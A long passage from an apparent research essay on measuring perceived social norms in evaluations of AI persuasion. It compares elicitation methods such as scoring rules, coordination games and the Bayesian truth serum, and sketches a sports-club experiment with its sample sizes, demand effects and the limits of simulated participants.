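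Such a bias can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an older experiment in which men were more confident than women about their performance, which helped explain why more men chose to compete. They reproduced both results when they withheld the figures from participants, but the gap in confidence disappeared when they showed the figures. In a persuasion evaluation, the same bias would make a real change in perceived norms look smaller. Suppose an AI system lowers people's estimate of local opposition to harassment from 65% to 40%. If everyone shifted their answers a quarter of the way towards 50%, the researchers would record a drop of about 19 points instead of 25.

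The size of the bias may differ when people estimate a survey percentage rather than report a known chance. But evaluators lose nothing by avoiding the risk. They can tell participants that honest answers give them the best chance of the prize and offer the formula to anyone who wants it. Only one of the 60 students who hadn't seen the figures asked for the details.

### The coordination game

*Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) describes a task in which participants try to match one another's answers, so researchers don't need to run a survey first. In the study, 199 people read about someone who could share money with a stranger, then rated each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The researchers then picked one action at random and paid everyone who had given it the most common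 rating in their session $5 at one site or $10 at another.

pay = $5 if your rating is the most common one, and $0 otherwise

These payoffs don't favour any particular rating, because everyone wins if they all choose the same one of the four. To succeed, participants need a shared idea of which rating others will pick, and Krupka and Weber argue that the social norm provides it. They left out a neutral rating because people might have settled on the middle of the scale.

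Participants in the game rated two actions differently even though both left the person with $8. Converted to a scale from −1 to +1, their ratings averaged −0.44 for starting with $10 and giving away $2, and −0.67 for starting with $5 and taking $3 from someone else. These ratings also helped predict how other people behaved when they played for real money.

The main worry is that people will coordinate on something other than the norm, such as the first answer on the list or what the law requires. Charness and colleagues describe one experiment in which smiling and frowning faces beside the ratings seemed to distort answers when the norm was unclear, but a second study didn't reproduce the effect. Other experiments found that people didn't shift their answers towards what the law requires. The risk therefore looks modest for well-known norms, but it is harder to rule out for new or disputed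 issues, where an AI system might have the most influence.

Pluralistic ignorance is a bigger problem for this method. In the invented town, residents who privately object to refusing service would still rate it "appropriate" to match the others, and everyone would win. The game would correctly measure what the town treats as its norm, but it would not show that the norm rests on a mistake about what others believe. Even a resident who knew the truth would do best to give the popular wrong answer if she thought her neighbours didn't know it.

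Evaluators would also have to choose whom participants should match. If people who have talked with a persuasive chatbot earn money for matching each other, their answers may all move towards the chatbot's position because they know the others heard it too. Asking them to match townspeople who never used the chatbot would avoid this. The instructions should also name the group, since Charness and colleagues report that Democrats and Republicans didn't use their own party's norms in the game unless the experiment drew attention to party.

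### Prelec's Bayesian truth serum

Neither matching method pays people for being honest about their own attitudes. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a scoring system that does, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each participant picks an answer and predicts what percentage of people will pick each of the possible answers. Her score is:

score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

In the first term, k is the answer she picked, x̄ₖ is the share of people who picked it and ȳₖ is the geometric average of everyone's predictions for it. The term is positive when her answer is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than people predicted. The second term scores her own predictions, yⱼ, across every possible answer j. It is zero if they are exactly right and negative otherwise. The positive weight α sets how much her predictions count.

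Suppose 62% of participants say that refusal is unacceptable and 38% say it is acceptable, but everyone predicted 45% "unacceptable" and 55% "acceptable". Those who said "unacceptable" get ln(0.62 / 0.45) = +0.32 for their answer, and those who said "acceptable" get ln(0.38 / 0.55) = −0.37. With α = 1, everyone also loses 0.06 for the inaccurate prediction.

Honest people in the minority lose, but they couldn't have known this when they answered. The system relies on how people reason from their own opinions. Someone who finds refusal unacceptable has her own opinion as extra evidence that people hold this view, so she should expect it to be somewhat more common than others predict. Someone with the opposite opinion should expect the same about his. Each therefore expects an honest answer to score best, provided everyone else is honest too.

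The prediction question makes this possible by letting researchers identify which answers were surprisingly common. It is also useful for a persuasion evaluation because it measures second-order beliefs and includes a payment for accuracy. One set of questions gives researchers respondents' own attitudes, their estimates of others' attitudes, and the gap between the two.

The reasoning assumes that participants start with the same beliefs about the population and differ only in their own opinions. A chatbot that gives some people false figures about public opinion breaks that assumption. If a participant learns that everyone underestimates opposition to refusal, she can raise her score by claiming to oppose refusal. The logarithm also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who predicts 0% for an answer that somebody picks, so researchers need to set a minimum prediction. Few participants could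 follow the formula, so most would have to trust that honest answers score best.

### Whether payment changes the answers

Payment usually makes little difference to norm ratings. *Elicitation of normative and fairness judgments* (Veselý, 2015) found virtually the same responses whether or not participants played the coordination game for money. *On the robustness of social norm elicitation* (König-Kersting, 2024) found the same in online experiments with more than 1,200 participants. In those experiments, simple unpaid questions about people's own beliefs and their beliefs about others also gave similar results.

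The largest test, *Incentivizing social norm elicitation* (Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo, 2026), found one important exception. It included three studies of the coordination game, with 5,114 people in total. In the first, a random half could earn £1 for each match, which was generous for a task of about five minutes. Paid participants spent 15 seconds longer on the task and were slightly more likely to remember a detail from one of the stories, but neither difference was statistically significant. One story mentioned an article claiming that people consider it very appropriate to ignore beggars. Participants who wanted to match each other could have used that phrase to coordinate, but paid and unpaid ratings were almost identical.

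Payment did seem to lower ratings of a drug company that raised its prices. The average was −0.87 with payment and −0.79 without, on a scale from −1 to +1. The researchers had predicted that payment would make people more lenient towards profit-seeking, so their one-sided test couldn't detect a change towards harsher ratings.

The exception came when participants had something to gain. In the second study, 2,512 people copied out strings of letters and numbers and learned that they had done better or worse than someone else. They then rated how appropriate most people would find it to give a bonus to the better performer. Without payment for accuracy, the average rating was 0.63 among those who stood to lose the bonus and 0.71 among those who stood to win it. With payment, both groups averaged 0.67. The bias was small. The paid and unpaid versions also ran at different times with different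 people, so something other than payment could have contributed to the difference. But the result makes sense, because payment gives people a reason not to give an answer just because it suits them.

Paying for accurate answers about others' beliefs can help in persuasion evaluations because someone who has just changed her mind about a policy may like to think that most people agree with her. Bicchieri and colleagues suggest that payment can also help when people want to make their community look good to outsiders.

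Fallucchi and colleagues also found that many participants hadn't understood the task. Before rating the first study's stories, only 57% of unpaid and 60% of paid participants correctly said that they were supposed to match other people's ratings rather than, for instance, give their own opinion. In the second study, the figures were 61% and 72%. Everyone then saw the correct answer, but some may still have given their own opinion. A direct question about how many people out of 100 hold a view is easier to understand.

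Complicated payment rules may not improve answers to direct questions either. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises an online study in which Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon compared simple unpaid questions with payment rules such as the binarized scoring rule. Despite their theoretical advantages, the payment rules didn't always produce better data.

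### Reliability

A question is reliable if people whose beliefs haven't changed give similar answers when asked again. The usual measure is test-retest reliability, the correlation between the same people's answers on two occasions. There is little test-retest evidence for norm questions, and the nearest evidence concerns group averages. Krupka and Weber found virtually no difference between ratings they collected from Pittsburgh and Michigan years apart, one set on paper and the other by computer. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, got similar ratings from people who divided money, people who received it and people with no stake.

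Averages can be stable even if individuals answer almost at random, because their errors cancel out. But how reliably individuals answer still affects how many participants an evaluation needs. If researchers adjust for answers given before the conversation, and those answers have a correlation of ρ with the later ones, the variance of the estimated effect falls to about 1 − ρ² of its unadjusted value. With a correlation of 0.8, they need 36% as many participants as without the adjustment. With a correlation of 0.5, they need 75%, about twice as many as with 0.8. Researchers can calculate the correlation from the control group if they ask it the norm question before and after a neutral conversation.

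Even a reliable question may not measure a norm. *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* argues that saying these experiments measure social norms is an overstatement, because they examine people's beliefs about norms and relate those beliefs to behaviour in a laboratory. This criticism is fair for claims about whole societies, but it matters less for a persuasion evaluation, where the belief is the outcome of interest.

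### Participants who look up the answer

Paying for accuracy gives participants a reason to look up the answer, which is easy to do in an online AI experiment. If a published poll gives the figure, participants who find it will report that figure instead of what they believed after the conversation. This could hide an effect of the AI system.

Chatbots can also help with questions that no poll has covered. Powdthavee and Geiger asked four AI models to predict the guesses of people in 125 countries about what share of their compatriots would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. Given only a country's name, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by an average of 7.6 percentage points. When it was also given the share who were actually willing, the error fell to 5.4 points. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better. A participant paid to predict other people's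 guesses accurately could therefore get a good answer from a chatbot in seconds.

Evaluators can make it harder for participants to look up answers by asking about an unpublished survey of a particular town and setting a short time limit. Fallucchi and colleagues allowed 20 seconds for their paid memory question. A small prize gives participants less reason to cheat, but also less reason to think. Cheating is largely not a problem when the questions are unpaid.

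| Method | What it elicits | Cost | Main failure | Does looking it up pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid question | A rough best guess | Lowest | Careless or convenient answers | No |
| Payment for an exact match | The likeliest single figure | First survey and small bonuses | Hides uncertainty | Yes, if the figure is public |
| Quadratic rule | The expected value | First survey and bonuses | Cautious people hedge | Yes, if the figure is public |
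| Binarized rule | The expected value, even from cautious people | First survey and prizes | Weak incentive; answers drift towards 50% if people see the numbers | Yes, if the figure is public |
| Coordination game | The rating people expect others to give | Bonuses and longer instructions | People may match on something else, or on a shared mistake | Partly, since a chatbot can suggest a likely rating |
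| Bayesian truth serum | Own attitude and a prediction of others' answers | Many participants and complex scoring | Assumes shared starting beliefs | Partly, for the prediction |

For most persuasion evaluations, the best starting point is to ask participants directly about the results of a recent local survey, because the question has a correct answer and participants can understand it. The case for paying for accuracy is less clear, but the evidence favours a small prize under the binarized rule, without telling participants the numbers behind it, when they might want to believe that others agree with them. Evaluators could offer the prize to a random half of participants and compare the two groups' answers to see whether payment made a difference for their own question.

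## An evaluation that could tell the positions apart

Much of the disagreement about perceived norms is about facts that an experiment could check. The design below is an illustration, and its figures are invented unless they come from a named study.

Researchers recruit sports clubs whose 30 or so members know one another. In an anonymous survey, they ask every member whether customers should object aloud when a café refuses to serve someone from a minority. Suppose 80% say yes, but members guess on average that only 60% of their club would say yes. An AI system could then raise their estimates just by telling them the true figure.

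### Four conversations and four outcomes

A few weeks later, each member has one of four conversations with an AI system:

- **Neutral chat:** the AI discusses an unrelated topic.
- **Arguments:** the AI gives reasons to object and never mentions what other people think.
- **Private claims:** the AI reports what the club's members said in the survey and gives no reasons of its own.
- **Shared claims:** the AI reports the same results, and participants know that everyone else in the club is hearing them too.

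That last notice is true only if every member of a club receives the shared claims, so those claims must go to whole clubs. In the remaining clubs, a computer randomly assigns each member to one of the other three conversations. The private claims resemble Arias's CD and the shared claims resemble his loudspeaker, except that who hears what depends on random assignment instead of terrain.

Everyone then says how far they agree that customers should object (own attitude), what percentage of their club they think agrees (perceived norm), and what percentage they think would think no worse of a member who objected (expected tolerance). Finally, they can sign a pledge to object if they ever see such a refusal. A random half learn that the researchers will publish only the number of signatures, and the other half learn that their club will receive a list of names. They learn this only after answering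 the other questions, so it can't affect those answers.

Researchers would have to check that the AI followed its instructions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told AI models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. When told to argue for the theory, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in only 21% of conversations and argued against it in 62.5%. In the club experiment, a second AI system could search the transcripts of the claims conversations for stray arguments, much as Google DeepMind's team searched for manipulative techniques.

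### What each side would predict

The table shows the changes that each side would expect, compared with the neutral chat.

| View | Conversation | Own attitude | Perceived norm | Expected tolerance | Private pledges | Visible pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring own attitudes is enough | Arguments | Rises | Rises through projection | Rises through projection | Rise | Rise |
| | Private or shared claims | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |
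| Counting private acts is enough | Any | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Same change as visible pledges | Same change as private pledges |
| Perceived norms add information | Arguments | Rises | Rises through projection | Rises through projection | Rise | Rise, unless members fear disapproval |
| | Private claims | Little change | Rises | Rises | Little change | Rise, or no change if Chwe is right |
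| | Shared claims | Little change | Rises | Rises | Little change | Rise most |

The most informative result would be a rise in visible pledges after the claims, with no change in participants' own attitudes or private pledges. An evaluator who recorded only attitudes and private acts would miss it. If perceived norms rose but neither kind of pledge did, the change in belief would not have affected pledging, and evaluators would have less reason to ask about norms. Visible pledges could even fall, as protest attendance did among the Hong Kong students who raised their estimates of turnout, so evaluators should use two-sided statistical tests.

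If perceived norms and visible pledges reliably rose together, evaluators would have reason to rely on the norm question for acts they can't safely stage, such as refusals of service. Four conversations are too few to establish this, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with other issues and groups.

There is already some evidence that AI affects private beliefs and public statements differently. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked 1,272 people to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they were to share it. Three of the four models changed belief by broadly similar amounts in both directions. After conversations against the theory, the share of participants who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After conversations in favour of the theory, the share who would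 post in its favour rose by no more than 9 points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about sharing information that may be false, and cite evidence that sharing it harms a person's reputation. They didn't ask participants how they thought others would react, so the experiment can't show whether expected disapproval held them back. The participants also only imagined posting, whereas the club members would be signing a real list.

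### Separating perceived norms from projection

A norm question can appear to detect social influence when it has only detected projection. Suppose a conversation raises members' own support for objecting by 10 points, and people project 0.3 of any change in their own attitude onto others. Their estimates of the club's support should then rise by 0.3 × 10 = 3 points through projection alone. If the estimates actually rise by 4 points, only 1 point is left to explain:

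unexplained change = change in perceived norm − projection × change in own attitude

Researchers can estimate the projection rate from the arguments conversation, because the AI says nothing about other people in it. If participants' own attitudes rise by 10 points and their perceived norms by 3, the rate is 0.3. But with about 1,100 people in each group, the margin of error would be roughly ±0.2. Projection alone could then produce a rise of 1 to 5 points, a range that includes the full 4, so researchers could conclude very little from the leftover point.

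The private claims give a clearer answer if they hardly change participants' own attitudes. Suppose they raise own attitudes by 2 points and perceived norms by 4. If projection raises perceived norms by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each point of change in own attitudes, it explains at most 1 point of the 4-point rise. At least 3 points remain, before allowing for sampling error in the 4-point estimate.

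Researchers shouldn't take the rate from surveys. Across 125 countries, Powdthavee and Geiger found that people's own willingness to pay for climate action strongly predicted how willing they thought others were, with a coefficient of 0.79. But part of that relationship reflects accurate perception, because people in countries where many are willing also have more willing people around them. The coefficient also comes from comparing countries, so it provides little evidence about what happens when one person changes her mind.

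The subtraction can also remove too much. A member who hears that most of her club would object may decide they are probably right. The perceived norm has then changed her own attitude, and the formula would wrongly count part of the change in perceived norm as projection. Researchers should report the full change in perceived norms first and the adjusted figure second.

### The problem with adjusting for attitudes afterwards

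A more obvious method, comparing people who ended up with the same personal attitude, can show an effect where there is none. Suppose half the members are optimists, who guess that 70% of their club would object, and half are pessimists, who guess 50%. The arguments persuade every optimist and no pessimist, and nobody's guess changes. After the neutral chat, everyone is still unconvinced, and their average guess is 60%. After the arguments, only the pessimists are unconvinced, and their average guess is 50%. Comparing the unconvinced members of the two groups would suggest that the arguments lowered perceived norms by 10 points.

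Sorting people by something the treatment may have changed undoes the benefit of random assignment, and *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) shows that the resulting error can be of any size and in either direction. Of 75 experimental articles in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, 46.7% adjusted for or selected on such a variable, and 12% used one that their own results showed the treatment had affected.

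Researchers don't need this adjustment when the conversations are separate, because they can compare everyone assigned to the private claims with everyone assigned to the neutral chat. They can safely adjust for answers from the first survey, which the conversations can't have affected. But they shouldn't drop participants who say they disbelieved the AI, or conversations in which the AI strayed from its instructions. Montgomery and colleagues warn that excluding people for such reasons causes the same bias.

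### Participants who repeat what the AI told them

Demand effects are a particular worry for claims about other people, because the AI supplies the answer. If the AI says that 80% of the club would object, a participant can enter 80 without believing it.

Research on demand effects is mostly reassuring. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with them. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, put strong pressure on participants to confirm or contradict four well-known results. They found no evidence that this pressure eliminated or reversed an effect, in the laboratory or on two online platforms. *Demand effects in survey experiments*, which covers more than 12,000 participants, also argues that online experiments are robust to the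 problem.

But experimenter demand can distort the size of an effect without changing its direction. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (De Quidt, 2018) describes a way to estimate how much demand could matter, by signalling to participants what the researchers hope to find. Across 11 standard tasks, the resulting bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. That is modest for most purposes, but on a question with a standard deviation of 25 points it is about 3 points, which might be as large as the effect a norm evaluation is designed to detect.

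Haaland, König and colleagues (2024), in *Information Experiments*, review several precautions that would suit the club experiment:

- The AI can quote a percentage, and the survey can then ask about the same belief in words as well as numbers.
- The neutral chat can include the figure 80% on an irrelevant subject. If estimates of the club's support move towards 80 there too, participants are anchoring on a number they have just seen.
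- Researchers can tell a random subset that they expect higher or lower answers, and see how far the answers move.
- A later survey can appear to be an unrelated study, with a different layout and consent form.

A small prize for accuracy could also help. Demand effects are unlikely to explain a gap between visible and private pledges within the same conversation, since both groups have heard the same thing from the AI.

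### Question order and later surveys

Asking members about their club in the first survey improves precision, but it may make them think about their neighbours' opinions when they otherwise wouldn't. *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses the choice between asking questions before a treatment, which can change how people respond to it, and asking them afterwards, when the treatment can change the answers.

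Their example is an experiment in Kenya's Rift Valley, where researchers tested whether campaign speeches about land appealed more to people who felt insecure about their own land. Asking about land rights before the speech could have put the subject in people's minds, but if the question came afterwards, the speech could already have made them feel less secure. The researchers therefore randomised whether the question came before or after. The speech appeared to work better on insecure people in both versions, but the difference was statistically significant only when the two were combined.

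In the clubs' first survey, researchers could likewise ask a random half of members to estimate their club's support. If the claims had similar effects in both halves, the early question probably did little harm. Blackwell and colleagues cite two recent studies in which question placement made little difference, but caution against assuming that this holds everywhere. Researchers should also randomize the order of the own-attitude and norm questions asked after the conversation, because a member who has just entered 90 for herself may start from that number when estimating her club's support.

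A survey a month or two later would show whether the changes last. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories about the attempt on Donald Trump's life and the killing of Charlie Kirk. One to two months later, belief in different conspiracy theories was lower in some analyses but not others. A delayed survey of perceived norms is harder to interpret because club members will have talked to one another by then. The claims may have reached people who had the neutral chat, so the difference between the groups could shrink even if the claims had a lasting effect.

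### How many people the experiment needs

The usual formula for comparing two equal groups is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (effect)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of the stated size. For a 3-point effect on a norm question with a standard deviation of 25, this gives 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 9, or about 1,089 people per group. If answers in the first survey correlate at 0.6 with the later ones, adjusting for them reduces the number by 36%, to about 697. If only half the members answered the norm question in the first survey, researchers would need about 850.

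Detecting effects on pledges requires larger samples. If 30% of members sign after the neutral chat, an experiment with 1,089 people per conversation, split between private and visible pledges, could reliably detect that the claims raised visible pledges by about 11 percentage points more than private ones. The corresponding difference in Pittsburgh was about 13 points, so the experiment could just detect an effect of that size. Detecting a 6-point difference would take about 3,700 people per conversation.

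Shared claims add to the cost because members of a club resemble and influence one another, so 30 people from one club provide less information than 30 strangers. The required number grows by a factor of:

1 + (people per club − 1) × correlation within clubs

With 30 people per club and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.45, which raises the sample from 1,089 people to about 2,670, or 89 clubs. The private claims, with 10 people in each of the other clubs, would need 1.45 times the original 1,089, or about 1,580 people. If the neutral chat and the arguments each have as many people as the private claims, the experiment needs about 7,400 people in nearly 250 clubs. Adjusting for the first survey could reduce this to about 4,700 people.

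### Simulated participants

Researchers could avoid recruiting clubs or misleading anyone if AI models could stand in for the participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this on 156 published studies. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But they produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people, and they tended to exaggerate effect sizes.

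That rules them out as a replacement here. If the case for measuring perceived norms is right, people's own attitudes and private pledges should not change after the claims, and a simulation that often finds effects where people show none can't test that prediction. The models also did worse on sensitive subjects such as race and gender, where the share of main effects they reproduced fell from 77% to 42%. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) similarly found that, when the task was to rate the accuracy of headlines, simulated participants could show whether an effect existed and its direction, but not reliably its size or how it varied between groups.

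Two experiments matched simulated participants to real ones. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people in the UK read Reddit comments on three topics and asked six models to predict each person's new opinion. The models predicted more frequent but smaller changes of opinion than people actually made, and most models predicted neutral positions too often. They couldn't predict people's new opinions at all without being given each person's earlier opinion.

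Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, tested 12 models as stand-ins for 341 people who had seen what others believed. They measured social influence as the correlation between how far a participant's view was from the others' and how far it then moved towards them. The six models that didn't reason before answering averaged 0.47, against 0.33 for people, and 11 of the 12 models conformed more than people did. Simulated club members would therefore probably exaggerate the effect of claims about others. How much they exaggerated it would probably depend on the model, as conformity did in YS's simulations.

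Models do better at estimating what people already believe. On 24 American climate policies, Powdthavee and Geiger's best model predicted the public's guesses about support to within an average of 3.7 points. But an evaluation requires estimates of how those guesses change after a conversation, which is a different task.

Simulations could still help researchers test a questionnaire before people answer it. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes doing this by reading the models' reasoning for signs that different demographic groups would interpret a question differently. That could reveal, for example, that some members might read "your club" as the first team and others as everyone who pays a subscription.

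Researchers can also combine simulated and human answers statistically. In simple form:

corrected effect = effect in a large simulation + (effect among real participants − simulated effect for those same participants)

Suppose the large simulation gives an effect of 8 points, while the real participants show 2.5 and their simulated counterparts show 7.5. The corrected effect is then 8 + (2.5 − 7.5) = 3 points. Hullman and colleagues consider this sounder than replacing people, because the human answers correct the simulation's bias, but they warn that the gain in precision may be modest. Proma and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.31 between simulated opinions and those real participants gave before seeing anyone else's. At that level, even unlimited simulated answers would reduce the number of people needed by only about 10%, much less than a good baseline question would.

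### Claims that might mislead participants

Falsely telling participants that others will tolerate mistreatment could cause the harm the evaluation is meant to detect. A participant might act on the claim or repeat it to someone outside the study, whom the researchers could not correct.

Corrections can work, at least briefly. Costello and colleagues warned participants in the consent form that they might see inaccurate information. In their first experiment, a model without safeguards raised belief in the conspiracy theory by 13.6 points. Participants then read that the AI might have used false information and had a second conversation, in which another AI rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 below where it had started. The researchers measured belief immediately afterward, so the result doesn't show whether the correction lasted.

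A correction about norms should aim for the true figure, because pushing people's estimates below where they started could create a new misperception. Claims shared with a group also need a correction shared with the whole group, so that each member knows the others have heard it.

False claims would also rule out most delayed surveys. Researchers would have to correct them before participants left, and a survey a month later would then measure the correction as well as the claim. True claims, like the election results in the Pittsburgh experiment, avoid this problem. They can still mislead if researchers choose them selectively, so participants should get the full survey results at the end.

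The club experiment uses true figures that encourage people to oppose discrimination. But people may react differently to claims that others tolerate discrimination, just as participants in the conspiracy experiments changed what they would post much more in one direction than the other. Evaluators could partly address this limitation with a harmless subject, such as a club's dress code, on which true claims can point either way.

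Some experiments also hide who is speaking. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), participants learned only afterwards whether they had talked with a person or an AI model. Research on fake accounts may need to hide this, but the club experiment doesn't, because its participants can know from the start that they are talking to an AI system.

### Costs and chance findings

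Asking participants about perceived norms costs much less than testing what their answers mean. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* reports paying online participants $15 an hour. At that rate, an extra minute of questions in an evaluation with 4,000 participants would cost $1,000. The full club experiment, with 7,400 people taking part for 20 minutes each, would cost about $37,000 in wages alone. Recruiting 250 clubs would probably cost more than that, and so would surveying a particular town to find out what its residents really think.

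Measuring more outcomes also raises the chance of a false positive. Comparing three conversations with the neutral chat on five outcomes (counting private and visible pledges separately) takes 15 tests. If the conversations had no effects and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 54%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Pohl and colleagues did this for their six models, which lowered the threshold to 0.83%, so GPT-5.2's apparent bias, with a p-value of 1.7%, was no longer significant. With 15 tests, the threshold would be 0.33%, and detecting a 3-point effect would take about 1,980 people per group instead of 1,089, before any adjustment for baseline answers or clubs.

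Researchers can keep the required sample smaller by naming a few main tests in advance. Three would be enough here: whether private claims change perceived norms, whether they change visible pledges more than private ones, and whether shared claims change visible pledges more than private claims do. With three tests, detecting a 3-point effect on perceived norms would require about 1,450 people per group.

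They should also report the predictions that failed. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) includes a table of every prediction the researchers registered beforehand, with its result. One was that participants in all three conditions would choose sponsored options more often than the 20% expected by chance. The table lists it as only partly supported, because the rate in one condition was 22.4%, which was not significantly above chance. In the club experiment, a table like this would keep a single significant change in expected tolerance from overshadowing 14 null results.
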